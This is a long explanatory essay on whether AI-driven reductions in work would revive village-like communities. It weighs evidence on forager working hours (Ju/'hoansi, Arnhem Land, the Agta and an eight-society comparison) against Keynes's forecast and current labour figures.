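# Would less work bring back village life? Evidence from pre-industrial working hours and from people who live without jobs

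## The claim, its three parts and the rival forecasts

In a post-work economy, most adults need to do little or no paid work. No country has one, but Karl Marx and Oscar Wilde imagined something like it in the nineteenth century. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question of what people will do all day, and with whom, if machines do most of the work. One popular answer is that people without jobs will drift back to the way most humans lived until a couple of centuries ago, in camps or villages where everybody knew everybody. Many writers add that people then worked less than an office worker does now.

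The idea that less work would bring back village life combines three claims. People before industry worked less than people in rich countries do today. Their small communities did well because the work was light. When paid work shrinks, people will form such communities again. Each claim can be false even if the others are true. Foragers may well have had short working days, but it does not follow that a laid-off accountant would move to a village. Writers who hold one of these claims often don't address the other two.

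### Did people before industry work less?

James Suzman, an anthropologist who has worked in southern Africa since 1991, is the best-known advocate of this claim today. In *How Hunter-Gatherers May Hold the Key to our Economic Future*, he says the Ju/'hoansi, a hunting and gathering people of the Kalahari, worked 15 to 17 hours a week in the 1960s. He thinks a week of that length was probably normal for much of the human past.

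Suzman makes the claim for foragers only. In his account, farming made labour more important, and farmers' fear of drought and famine left us with the habit of working hard. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky, in *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves*, puts the change much later, with the race to consume ever more beginning in the late nineteenth century at the earliest. The disagreement matters here because a village is normally a farming settlement. If Suzman is right, work was light in forager camps and became drudgery by the time people lived in villages, but if Skidelsky is right, peasants may also have stopped working once they had enough.

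Settling the question requires figures for hours of work and leisure, which depend on what the researcher counts. The *food quest* is time spent hunting, fishing and gathering, but not cooking, making tools, doing housework or caring for children. *Total work* is all productive activity, paid or unpaid, including the tasks above. *Leisure* is the waking time left after total work and personal care.

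The length of the Ju/'hoansi working week depends on what counts as work. Richard Lee, the anthropologist who recorded their hours in the 1960s, found that adults spent about 17 hours a week getting food. Making and mending tools, cooking and other housework took roughly another 25, for a total of about 42. Neither figure includes childcare. The fair comparison for the 42 hours is a modern job plus housework. Writers who compare the 17 hours with a 40-hour job leave out the housework that employees also do.

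Counts of modern free time can go wrong in the same way. In *The Future of Leisure*, the workplace writer Andy Spence (2026) calculates that a 40-hour job leaves 72 waking hours a week to fill. The sum is right (seven days of 16 waking hours make 112), but the 72 hours include time spent on laundry, the school run and the commute, so leisure in the stricter sense is a good deal less.

Researchers measure hours mainly in two ways. In a *spot check*, the researcher notes what a person is doing at random or fixed moments, and the share of notes that show an activity gives the share of time spent on it. If a researcher makes all her notes between six in the morning and eight in the evening, and 18 of every 100 notes on a woman show her cooking, then the woman cooks for about 18% of those fourteen hours, or two and a half hours a day. The method works even with people who have no clock and cannot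 write. But it misses whatever happens at night, and when somebody is away hunting, the researcher has to ask others what he is doing.

In a *time diary*, people write down what they did in each short interval of a day. The American Time Use Survey uses a variant in which interviewers telephone people and take them through the previous day from start to finish. Diaries cover evenings and trips out of town, but they handle simultaneous activities poorly because most analyses file each interval under one main activity. This is a problem for the present question because people in a small community often work and talk at the same time, and an hour spent shelling nuts with three neighbours is counted as food preparation.

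Medieval peasants left neither kind of record. Historians have to infer the *working year*, the number of days a person worked in a year, from indirect evidence such as wages and prices, and their estimates differ widely.

### Did light work hold the communities together?

Suzman comes closest to saying so. He measures a civilisation's success by how long it lasts, calls the Bushmen the most successful in history on that measure, and attributes their success mainly to working only until their immediate needs were met. But a people can last a long time for many reasons, and survival is a weak test of whether a community is good to live in.

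His own account also leaves room for the possibility that community life produced the short hours. He ends by conceding that easy living among the Ju/'hoansi needed people who cared little for accumulating wealth and who all took part in "jealously enforcing their fierce egalitarianism". On that reading, people shared food and held back anyone who tried to get ahead, so nobody had a reason to work longer.

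Brink Lindsey, a writer at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, disagrees with the claim even more strongly. He thinks people build strong relationships by doing necessary things together, and he writes that "they need to depend on each other". In his account, the home used to be a place of production, and churches and friendly societies helped members through illness and bad luck. Now the market and the welfare state do these jobs, and the ties have weakened because people rely on each other less. If Lindsey is right, work held the old communities together, and machines that took over the remaining chores would weaken the ties that are left.

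Better evidence comes from cases in which work became lighter while much else stayed the same, and from comparisons of small societies that work long hours with those that work short ones. Descriptions of village life can't show which side is right, because both sides can cite the same villages.

### Will people form such communities again?

A *village-like community* here means a few dozen to a few hundred people who live near each other, meet often, help each other and enforce their own norms. Enforcing norms is as much a part of the definition as helping each other.

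The plainest forecast that such groups will return comes from Praxis, a venture with an interest in the outcome because it wants to found a new nation. Praxis Nation's *Life After Labor* argues that railways and the telegraph pulled production out of small towns and into cities, and that people followed the jobs, giving up their local ways of life for wages. It predicts that AI will now take over the coding, financial analysis and legal work on which city economies rest. People will then choose where to live by whose way of life suits them, and "will re-sort into tribes" along cultural, religious and ethnic lines. The essay gives Israel, the Mormons and the Amish as existing examples.

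This argument has a gap, because losing city jobs removes one reason to live in a city without giving people a reason to live in a tribe. People also live in cities for hospitals, family, restaurants and the chance to meet strangers, and AI takes none of these away. The examples are not communities of leisure either. Religion or nationhood brought them together, and the Amish are famous for hard work.

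Lindsey wants something similar, but he offers it as a proposal. He pictures pioneer communities of a few dozen to a few thousand residents who grow much of their own food, generate their own electricity, teach their own children and look after their ageing parents. Governments would help by providing free or cheap land, as the United States did for settlers under the Homestead Act of 1862. He hopes that more than a tenth of households might live this way after some decades. He admits that no popular movement is campaigning for this, which is some evidence that people won't do it unprompted.

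Lindsey's pioneers would spend less time in paid employment and much more on gardens, solar panels, lessons and care, so their total work might not fall at all. This fits his view that shared tasks create bonds, but it is very different from the picture of villagers with plenty of free time.

ArtsJournal's *Reading Brink Lindsey's The Permanent Problem* (2026), a review of the book in which Lindsey developed these ideas, warns that frontier communities can turn out very badly because many people would like to rule one as a dictator. The reviewer shares Lindsey's wish for more face-to-face contact but expects to find it in existing towns, big and small, and notes that urbanisation shows no sign of slowing.

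In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson recalls that women whom society kept out of paid work found meaning in relationships and community life. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual tasks.) Their example shows that people can belong to a community without earning a wage. It is weaker evidence about life with little work, because most of those women ran households without machines.

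### Keynes's fifteen-hour week and the hours people work now

The most famous forecast of a future with little work is John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which dates from the start of the Great Depression. Keynes predicted that within a hundred years the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high, provided there were no important wars and no important growth in population. He distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, from relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above other people. Relative needs may have no limit, but absolute needs can be met, and Keynes thought most people would then turn their energies to other things.

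Keynes chose fifteen hours as enough work to keep people contented, not as an estimate of the labour that production would still require, and later accounts often miss this. He thought people had worked for so many generations that they would still need some work, and he proposed sharing out what was left in three-hour shifts because "three hours a day is quite enough" to satisfy the old habit. Suzman, who sees a fifteen-hour week in the Kalahari, is therefore comparing the time foragers needed to get food with the amount of work Keynes thought people would need for their peace of mind.

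Keynes was gloomy about how people would use their leisure. He called it a fearful problem for the ordinary person who no longer had "roots in the soil or in custom". For evidence he looked to the wealthy, who already lived without economic pressure, and he thought most of them had failed to handle leisure well, especially those with an independent income "but no associations or duties or ties". So Keynes thought traditional society had made free time easier to bear, but he did not predict a return to it. He expected people to learn, with a little more experience, to live better than the rich of his day.

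Productivity has kept pace with Keynes's forecast, but working hours have not fallen as far as he expected. Hours in rich countries have halved since the 1870s, as Spence notes, but much of that fall came before Keynes wrote, and in many countries it has slowed in recent decades. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and that the well-off then took most of the gains in productivity. Suzman estimates that productivity growth alone should have cut the working week to 11 hours or less by now, but a full-time job still takes around 40, four years before the date Keynes set.

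AI has not changed employment much so far. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026), although hiring had stalled. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is a small number in a workforce of around 170 million, and Goldman also estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above trend. However, the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for a job, and it would not change if everybody kept a job and worked half a day less.

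The economist Alex Tabarrok told Fortune that people who hear of less work think first of unemployment, when it could equally mean a shorter week, more holidays, a longer childhood or a longer retirement. The headline of the interview, *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026), equates 40% unemployment with a three-day week, since 60 people working five days and 100 people working three days both supply 300 days of labour. But in the first case 40 people have no job and the other 60 have no more free time than before, while in the second all 100 have two extra days off and still have colleagues. Forecasts about community life need to specify which of these they assume, and most do not.

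### Four forecasts

The hopeful forecast is that people will return to few wants and close ties. In Quartz's *What the Kalahari Bushmen can teach us*, Suzman argues that automation is a chance to make work less central to life. He takes the foragers as proof that people can be content with little, though he thinks societies would have to deal with inequality first. In *Can AI Rewild Us?*, the essayist Lindsey Zuloaga sees early signs of this return in a couple who have cut back on work to hike, cook and see their friends. They seem to her closer to our ancestors than their employed neighbours are.

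In a less cheerful forecast, people also live through their relationships, but in closed circles. Clara Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, expects that when people can no longer earn respect by what they do, they will get it from whom they know and which group they belong to. Such groups tend to watch their members closely and keep outsiders out.

Others expect people to spend the extra time alone in front of screens. Spence argues that platforms are already capturing the time freed from work, and IAI's *A coming age of leisure is a dangerous myth* describes people spending their evenings on their phones in bed, on the train and in company. According to survey figures Stevenson cites, Americans' average time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, mostly before the pandemic. Paid work did not collapse in those years, so something other than joblessness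 was reducing the time friends spent together.

The remaining forecast is conditional. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a Google DeepMind review of research on the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and others, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) conclude that wellbeing without a job depends on whether people chose to stop, on what replaces the job's *latent benefits*, and on the surrounding norms and safety nets. Latent benefits are what a job provides other than pay, namely structure, company, status, activity and shared purpose. On this view, a village-like community is one possible replacement for the job, alongside volunteering, hobbies and state-provided jobs.

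## The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari: hours of work and life in camp

The Ju/'hoansi live in the north-western Kalahari, on both sides of the border between Botswana and Namibia. Older texts call them the !Kung. The slash and exclamation mark in these names stand for clicks. Outsiders have long grouped them with neighbouring peoples as Bushmen or San. In the 1960s most of the Ju/'hoansi around Dobe, a waterhole on the Botswana side, still lived mainly by hunting and gathering. The belief that people worked little before farming owes much to Richard Lee's four-week record of who went out for food there.

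### Four weeks at Dobe

On his first full day in the field, Lee drove some neighbours to a grove of mongongo trees, whose nuts are their staple food. In two hours each woman picked enough to feed one person for ten days. Lee (2013), in *The Dobe Ju/'hoansi*, concedes that his truck had saved them about six hours of walking, and at the time he could not tell whether it was normal to gather this much. In July 1964 he started a work diary to find out.

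For 28 days, from 6 July to 2 August, Lee checked the whole camp at sunrise and sunset to record what everyone had done that day. He counted visitors so that he knew how many people were eating, noted what the hunters brought home, and weighed samples of what the women carried. The camp held between 23 and 40 people, with an average of 31 a night. Unlike a spot check, his method covered whole days rather than single moments. He counted a day as work if a man went hunting, but not if he stayed in camp, even if he spent the afternoon scraping a hide.

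Adults in the camp went out for food on 199 of 562 person-days, or 35%. That is about two and a half days a week per adult (Lee gives 2.4), ranging from 1.9 in the lightest week to 3.2 in the busiest. Men spent 2.7 days a week getting food and women 2.1, although women brought in 55% of it.

To turn days into hours, one has to know how long a working day lasted. Lee's weekly hours imply a day of eight hours for men and six for women, and much of the confusion in later accounts starts here. Marshall Sahlins, an American anthropologist, took six hours for everybody and arrived at about 15 hours a week. Lee himself writes of about 20 hours in one passage and of 20 to 30 in another, while his table gives an average of 17.1. Popular writers often quote 12 to 19 hours, which is roughly what six-hour days give for the lightest and the busiest week. All these figures describe the food quest alone.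 Lee's full estimate, in hours per week, looks like this:

| Activity | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food quest | 21.6 | 12.6 | 17.1 |
| Making and mending tools | 7.5 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Housework, including cooking | 15.4 | 22.4 | 18.9 |
| Total | 44.5 | 40.1 | 42.3 |

The second row covers making about 28 kinds of tools, sewing hide clothing, and building huts. Housework includes butchering, fetching water and firewood, cleaning, and preparing food, with nut cracking alone taking an hour a day. Counting only the food quest therefore leaves out half of the men's work and about two-thirds of the women's. Women carried small children while they gathered, so some of the missing childcare overlaps with hours already counted, but the rest would raise the women's total.

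Lee's comparison with modern life exaggerates how much less the Ju/'hoansi worked. He cites a 1975 Canadian study for the claim that wage-earners, especially those with many children, do up to 40 hours of housework and shopping a week on top of their jobs. With a 40-hour job, that makes 80 hours, but this is the top of a range, and he compares it with an average for the Ju/'hoansi. An employee with a 40-hour job and 15 hours of housework and shopping works 55 hours a week, 13 more than the average at Dobe. Somebody with a half-time job and 20 hours of housework works 40 hours, slightly less than the Dobe average. So the Ju/'hoansi probably worked about a quarter less than a full-time employee who also runs a household.

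### Sahlins and the camps in Arnhem Land

Sahlins made these numbers famous. At the 1966 conference "Man the Hunter" he described hunter-gatherers as the original affluent society, and he later expanded the remark into an essay. *The Original Affluent Society* defines an affluent society as one in which people easily satisfy all their material wants. They can do so by producing a great deal or by wanting little, and Sahlins called the second way the Zen road to affluence. In his view, hunter-gatherers wanted few things, had tools good enough to get them, and stopped when they had enough. Possessions were a burden to people who had to carry everything they owned.

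Sahlins's other main evidence came from Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where Frederick McCarthy and Margaret McArthur recorded how a few Aboriginal groups spent their days in 1948. He used two of these groups. The Fish Creek group, recorded for 14 days, had nine adults and no children. The Hemple Bay group, recorded for seven days, had eight adults and five children and infants. Men and women worked a little under four hours a day at Fish Creek and a little over five at Hemple Bay, or about 26 and 36 hours a week. Fish Creek even supported a craftsman who hardly ever hunted and spent most of his time talking, eating and sleeping.

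These hours include preparing food and repairing weapons, but Lee's 17 hours do not. Sahlins noticed this and concluded that the two peoples probably worked about equally hard. Lee's later table supports this, since getting food and doing housework at Dobe took 36 hours a week in total, the same as at Hemple Bay. Estimates of 15 and 36 hours a week can therefore describe much the same life, depending on which tasks are counted.

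Sahlins was also more careful than most people who cite him. He expressed serious reservations about drawing general conclusions from Arnhem Land alone, because the study was short, the hunters had metal tools, and fewer people were left to compete for food. He gave the study weight because other reports were similar. Two explorers of the 1830s and 1840s, George Grey and John Eyre, had written that Aboriginal Australians could find a day's food in two to four hours. But Grey was not a neutral witness, and a couple of pages after writing about plentiful food, he described two hungry periods in the year.

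### Hunger, short studies and the meaning of leisure

In *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"*, the anthropologist David Kaplan (2000) collects specialists' objections. He points out that the Fish Creek adults were living at a mission station when the researchers persuaded them to take part. They were used to flour and rice, and on the fifth day several men, tired of wild food, walked to the settlement of Oenpelli to buy flour and rice. The researchers persuaded them to continue. Jon Altman, who re-examined the material in 1984, added that a group without children has fewer people to feed and that two weeks cannot represent a year that includes floods and droughts. He concluded that Sahlins had greatly overestimated the leisure of Aboriginal people in the past, and that affluence in Arnhem Land is more modern than original. Given these objections, the Fish Creek record is very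 weak evidence about foragers in general.

The Dobe diary is better because Lee followed people living as they normally did, but it covers July, before the hardest part of the year. Between August and October, water is short and the best foods near the waterholes are gone. In June 1964, the women at Dobe walked a round trip of 9 to 14 kilometres a day to the mongongo groves, and by August they walked 19. In his doctoral thesis, Lee wrote that life in the lean months approached the precarious conditions that people associate with hunting and gathering.

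Lee has two answers to the charge that he chose an easy month. Patricia Draper observed seven other camps, 70 miles to the south, in 1969 and found an average of 2.3 days a week spent on food, almost the same as his 2.4. Lee and the demographer Nancy Howell also weighed 201 people in July, October and January. Adults lost between 0.7% and 2.3% of their weight from October to January, much less than the seasonal losses of 6% or more in some African farming societies. Edwin Wilmsen, another anthropologist who worked in the Kalahari, disputed this reading of the weights. People can also keep a steady weight while being thin all year.

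In a passage Kaplan quotes, Howell wrote that "the !Kung are very thin and complain often of hunger", and that hunger probably contributed to many deaths from infections and parasites. About half of all children died, and life expectancy at birth was around thirty. Lee replied that doctors were judging thinness by Western standards, though he conceded that undernutrition in childhood might help to explain why Ju/'hoansi adults were so small. The death rates are a strong reason not to call the Ju/'hoansi affluent, but they are weaker evidence about working hours. Howell agreed with Lee about the hours, and saw a great deal of leisure in camp even in the worst time of the year.

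The most important disagreement is over why people stopped working when they did. Sahlins inferred from the short hours that they had what they wanted. Kaplan lists other possible reasons, including heat and trips that would bring in too little to be worth the effort. The G/wi of the central Kalahari, for example, rest in the shade from ten until four to avoid heatstroke. Melvin Konner, who also worked among the Ju/'hoansi, imagined a woman who has eaten little but nuts all week and goes hungry for a day rather than walk ten miles in the heat with a child on her back, and he did not think she was affluent. In 1974 storms destroyed most of the mongongo crop around /Xai/xai, a waterhole south of Dobe, and by August people had more or less stopped looking for food because there was nothing worth hunting or gathering. They sat about, talked and mended their tools, so measured by hours alone they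 had plenty of leisure.

The way foragers responded to new goods is also evidence against Sahlins's view that they were content with little by conviction. Altman observed that Australian hunter-gatherers wanted rifles, cars and video recorders as soon as they could get them. Wilmsen reported that people in the Kalahari hardly touched a good nut crop in 1980 because they preferred maize meal. But several specialists whom Kaplan cites still accept a weaker version of the thesis, in which foragers had a lot of free time but also hungry spells and high death rates. Researchers have since measured work more thoroughly, among the Agta of the Philippines and in the eight-society comparison of *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, so the argument no longer depends on the Dobe diary alone.

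### Sharing, mockery and leaving

People spent this free time in small camps. In 1968 Lee counted 18 camps in the Dobe area, with 4 to 34 residents each and an average of just under 18. Most were too small to count as a village-like community, but none was isolated. Relatives visited each other for weeks, and occasionally up to 200 people from eight or more camps came together to dance, trade gifts and arrange their affairs. The huts stood three to five metres apart in a circle, with their openings towards the middle, and people used them mainly for storage. They ate, talked and slept outside by the fire, in view of everyone else.

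Lee thinks sharing was the one thing that made this life possible, and his hunting figures show why. In the four weeks of the diary, seven men hunted for a combined 78 days and made 18 kills, so a hunter came home with nothing on about three hunting days out of four. One man with good dogs supplied two-thirds of all the meat. A family that ate only what its own men killed would have gone without meat for most of the month. People grumbled constantly about sharing and did not do it out of special kindness. Lee writes that they did it because it worked.

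They also took care that nobody became important by feeding the others. A hunter who had killed a large antelope was supposed to sit down quietly and say that he had seen nothing much. When the others went to fetch the animal, they complained loudly about being dragged out for a pile of bones, and he had to agree. Lee calls this insulting the meat. A healer named Tomazho explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to see other people as his servants, and that "someday his pride will make him kill somebody". The owner of the arrow had the right to distribute the meat, and since men and women lent arrows to each other, the owner was often not the hunter.

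The same pressure ensured that old people were cared for. Lee and his colleagues interviewed eight frail elders and found that 44 people were looking after them. Most elders still complained of neglect, which was a way of reminding everybody what they owed. One elder said his family had abandoned him when he was injured, but he roared with laughter when Lee showed him a photograph, from an earlier edition of Lee's book, of relatives surrounding him and trying to cure him. Wanting to live alone was not respectable, and one young person told the researchers that "only a crazy person would live alone."

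When people could no longer bear the others in their camp, they left. A dry-season hut took three or four days to build and a rainy-season hut one, and everyone had rights to the land around at least two waterholes, their father's and their mother's. Lee remarks that camps moved more often because people ran out of patience than because they ran out of food. For years, two brothers-in-law at Dobe repeatedly split up after arguments and rejoined each other a season later. Of the 16 camps in 1964, six had broken up by 1973, and six new ones had formed. Ties between people lasted, but the members of a camp kept changing, which is hard to reproduce where people own houses or have children in school.

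Leaving did not always prevent violence. Lee had read that the Ju/'hoansi were harmless and was inclined to believe it, until informants kept dating events by who had killed whom. He eventually recorded 22 killings between 1920 and 1955 in the Dobe area and neighbouring districts. All 25 killers were men, and 15 of the 22 deaths belonged to feuds, in which one killing led to the next. Even with a generous estimate of 5,000 inhabitants for the whole area, the rate was about 13 killings a year per 100,000 people, roughly twice the recent American rate. With no police or chief, the community's last resort was to kill the killer. After one man who had murdered repeatedly died in an ambush, men and women stabbed his body so that all of them shared the responsibility. After 1948 the Ju/'hoansi could take quarrels to the court of a headman from the Tswana, the dominant people of Botswana. They did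 so eagerly, because an outside authority spared them the risk of revenge.

### Talk by day and by firelight

In *Embers of society* (2014), Polly Wiessner, an anthropologist who has known the Ju/'hoansi since the 1970s, examined what they talked about and how they used the hours that firelight added to the day. According to a summary on the website Peaceful Societies, she took notes on conversations at Dobe and /Xai/xai in July, August and November 1974, and kept those in which at least five adults talked for 20 to 30 minutes or longer. Between 2011 and 2013 she went back to check the old stories with people who remembered them.

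| Share of conversations | By day | By night |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, criticism and gossip | 34% | 7% |
| Economic matters, such as hunting plans | 31% | 4% |
| Jokes | 16% | not reported |
| Stories | 6% | 81% |

The night column and the daytime figure for stories come from the report in the South China Morning Post. People who argued by day about a failing marriage told stories at night about marriages long ago. The stories were about people everybody knew, and listeners rolled about laughing, or cried. The stories rarely had a moral or a hero. People sometimes quarrelled after dark too, hurling insults from one hearth to the next.

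Wiessner's earlier paper, *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, used 308 conversations from 1974 and from 1996 and 1997. People praised or criticised somebody's behaviour in 193 of them, and Peaceful Societies reports that 171 of those, more than half of all the conversations, were critical. The notes from 1974 date from months when the nut crop around /Xai/xai had failed, so hunger may explain some of the complaints. The sample includes only conversations among three or more adults, so it leaves out private talk between two people, who may have spoken more gently or gossiped more.

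### Free time or mutual need

People in the camps both had free time and needed one another, so no count from a single year can separate the effects of the two. Wiessner's work suggests that they were closely connected. She estimates that adding the time people spent keeping up their relationships turns a 14-hour week of looking for food into a 40-hour one. Much of that added time went into *hxaro*, a system of gifts in which the return comes months or years later and need not match the first gift in value. One man told Lee, "we don't trade with things, we trade with people". People could go to a partner at a distant waterhole when the rain failed at home or a quarrel became dangerous. So they spent a large part of their leisure insuring themselves against hunger, and they would have had less reason to do so if hunger had not threatened them.

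Living together also shortened the working week. Wiessner found that men who had killed several large animals stopped hunting for a while and let others feed them, and that women rarely gathered more than their families could eat in a few days. They would have given any extra to people who asked for it, since refusing was shameful. This supports the view that sharing produced at least some of the leisure, and it weakens the hope that more leisure would lead people to share.

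After 1970, more and more Ju/'hoansi lived from cattle, and in their new villages the huts stood in a crescent facing the animals' pen. Lee saw this as a shift from depending on each other to depending on livestock. In the 1980s an old woman complained to him that her brothers, who now lived half a mile away, no longer looked after her, and he thought this might reflect a real retreat into the smaller family. But her brothers said they sent her food and water, and healing dances and the care of the old continued. Settlement, government food relief, alcohol and the law all arrived in the same decades, so the new layout suggests, but doesn't prove, that living from cattle made people depend less on each other.

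The evening stories did not depend on a short working week. Nobody could gather roots in the dark, and farmers who had ploughed all day could also spend the evening by a fire. The stories are still the best evidence that free time supported camp life, since they produced no food and people clearly loved them. Wiessner ends her paper by asking what happens when artificial light turns such evenings into working time. People with electric light have lost those hours to television as well as to work.

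### Suzman's step from the Kalahari to automation

James Suzman bases his hope that automation will make work less central to life on the contentment of these foragers, but he says societies must deal with inequality first. The Ju/'hoansi give him good reason to say so, because their modest wants went together with a daily effort to stop anyone from having more than the rest. When watches and shoes arrived, people wanted those as well.

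Suzman's condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because the Ju/'hoansi evened out differences face to face. They could see what hung in each other's huts, ask for it, and insult the meat a hunter brought back. People can't do the same to a shareholder in a company that owns the machines. A government could tax that shareholder and pay everybody an income, which would satisfy the condition without bringing neighbours together. The income would also remove the need that made the Ju/'hoansi put up with one another's demands.

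## The Agta and eight other small societies: better measurements of work and leisure

Since Lee's four weeks at Dobe, other anthropologists have recorded how hundreds of adults spend their days, including chores and childcare. They found that foragers have a good deal of free time, but that their total work is much closer to 50 hours a week than to 15.

### Ten Agta camps

The Agta live on the north-eastern coast of Luzon, the largest island of the Philippines. They fish, hunt, and gather plants and honey, and some also work in their neighbours' rice fields. Agta camps are much alike except in how much farm work their members do, so comparing them isolates the effect of farming better than comparing foragers in one country with farmers in another, where climate and custom also differ.

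Dyble, Thorley and colleagues made spot checks in ten camps between March and August 2014, four times a day at three-hour intervals. *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (2019) reports their 10,706 observations of 359 people, 142 of them adults. The percentages below are shares of daylight time. The last column converts them into hours, assuming twelve hours of daylight a day, or 84 a week.

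| Activity | Men | Women | All adults | Hours a week, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work outside camp | 41.1% | 17.3% | 29.2% | 24.5 |
| Chores | 20.2% | 27.7% | 24.0% | 20.2 |
| Childcare | 4.9% | 19.5% | 12.2% | 10.2 |
| Leisure | 33.8% | 35.5% | 34.7% | 29.1 |

The Agta work about 25 hours a week if you count only work outside camp, 45 if you add chores, and 55 if you also add childcare. The 45-hour figure is close to the 42 hours that Lee calculated for the Ju/'hoansi, who live on another continent and whose total also leaves out childcare. Two peoples are a small sample, but the agreement makes it less likely that either figure is a fluke.

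Men and women had the same amount of leisure, although they spent the rest of the day very differently. Mothers of children under two spent 30% of daylight on childcare and 13% on work outside camp, yet they had about as much leisure as other women. People over 50 had the most leisure, at well over 40% of daylight.

Non-foraging work, mostly farm labour, made up between 0% and 80% of a camp's outside work. Comparing the camps, Dyble and colleagues found that leisure was about 1.9 percentage points lower for every ten points of non-foraging work. At that rate, people in a camp that only foraged would have about 12 more hours of leisure a week than people in a camp at 80%. The University of Cambridge, where the lead researcher worked, puts outside work at about 20 hours a week for foragers and 30 for people who mainly farmed.

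Women accounted for most of this loss of leisure. In the camps that farmed most, they had about half as much leisure as in camps that only foraged. Their chores did not shrink noticeably, so they did most of their field work in what had been free time. Men's leisure fell less, and the fall could be due to chance. But with only ten camps, the estimate for men is so imprecise that their true loss could be as large as the women's.

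Dyble and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference between the sexes, none of which they could test. Women may find it easier to take over farm work than hunting or spearfishing, which take years to learn. Customs about who does what may be looser for new kinds of work. And men, who already spent two-fifths of the day working outside camp, may have had no more rest to give up.

The comparison between camps is the best evidence so far that farm work cuts into foragers' leisure, but it has limits. Camps did not take up farm work at random; those near the fields, or more interested in the wages, did more of it. The observations also come from the dry months, when the weather was good for fishing and the rice farms needed labour. Few Agta own rice fields, so the researchers largely measured the effect of working for other people.

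The foraging camps also don't show how long people worked before there were farmers. The Agta sell or barter about half of the fish and meat they catch. They can trade a kilogram of fish for about a kilogram of rice, which contains roughly three and a half times as many calories. Some of the Agta foragers' leisure therefore depends on farmers who grow rice for them.

### Company and kinship in camp

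The researchers also noted who was within about ten metres of whom. Adults spent 72% of their leisure near at least one other adult, and at those times an average of 2.2 others were nearby. Men and women hardly differed in this. People this close together may not have been talking, and in a small camp it takes some effort to be further apart. Still, the figures suggest that most free time was at least potentially social. They cover only leisure, so they leave out company during tasks such as cooking or mending nets.

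About half of these contacts were between people unrelated by blood or marriage. Dyble, Migliano and colleagues (2021), in *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, reconstructed the family trees of 271 adults in 15 camps. On a scale where siblings score 0.5 and first cousins 0.125, an adult's average relatedness to the other adults in camp was 0.074, slightly closer than a cousin's child. An earlier anthropologist reported that newcomers needed a family tie to only one member of the camp to join.

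The average household had relatives of the husband or the wife in 6.7 of the 15 camps and could have moved to any of them. Many did move. On an index where 1 means a camp's membership stayed the same between the researchers' visits and 0 means it changed completely, the average was 0.51.

The ten camps in the time study averaged 36 residents, and the largest had 100. *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children* (2023) gives an average of 49, with a range from a single household of seven people to a camp of 156. These numbers are in the lower part of the range for a village-like community. Other foragers live in groups of similar size. *Co-Residence Patterns in Hunter-Gatherer Societies Show Unique Human Social Structure* (Hill, Walker and colleagues, 2011) found that the average person in 32 foraging societies lived in a band with about 28 adults. Hadza camps in Tanzania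 have about 30 adults, according to *Status does not predict stress*, and move about every six weeks.

Farm work changed the working day more than it changed the groups themselves. Camps that did more farm work tended to be larger, but their members were as closely related as one would expect in a camp of that size. Nobody has reported whether people in the farming camps also spent less time together, which would directly test the idea that light work holds a community together.

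Recent research on the Hadza also makes it doubtful that people in such camps share out of natural generosity. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* (2026) describes an experimental game in which Hadza players rarely shared equally when they could keep more, and often took everything. The anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes and his colleagues argue in Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) that social pressure, rather than altruism, often keeps foragers equal. This fits what Lee and Wiessner saw among the Ju/'hoansi, who complained until others shared. A game removes much of the pressure that people normally live with, so it doesn't show how they share in everyday life.

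### Eight societies and fourteen rich countries

The Agta study shows what happens to one people as they take up farm labour. In *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* (2019), Rahul Bhui, Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich asked more broadly whether people work longer when more of their work is for sale or for wages. They used records from a University of California, Los Angeles project in which anthropologists made spot checks of randomly chosen people in small societies between 1972 and 1987. Eight of the societies had good enough data, with a total of 45,019 observations of 863 adults.

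The Efe of what was then Zaire lived mostly by foraging, the Kipsigis of Kenya herded cattle, and the Madurese of Indonesia farmed. The other five were two Machiguenga communities in Peru, the Mekranoti in Brazil, and the Ye'kwana and Yukpa in Venezuela. All five grew crops in gardens, and some also foraged. The sample is weighted toward the Kipsigis, who account for about two-fifths of the observations.

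Bhui and colleagues define work broadly, to include getting and preparing food, housework, making things, childcare, and all commercial activity, from wage labour to shopping. They also count learning, which most definitions of total work leave out. Some learning helps people trade and some doesn't, so they ran every calculation twice, once with learning as commercial work and once without.

The researchers calculated each person's weekly working hours and the commercial share of those hours. For each society, they then fitted a line, adjusted for age, showing how working hours change as the commercial share rises from zero to 100%. In their statistical model the eight lines are assumed to be related, so the line for a society with few observations depends more on the other seven.

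Men who did no commercial work worked about 45 to 47 hours a week. For men whose work was entirely commercial, the model predicts 10 to 15 hours more. The estimated probability that men's hours rise with commercial work is 91% or 99.5%, depending on how learning is classified. Women who did no commercial work worked about 53 hours a week, and the model predicts little difference for women whose work was entirely commercial. The estimates range from no change to a fall of 3 hours, but a small rise is also consistent with the data.

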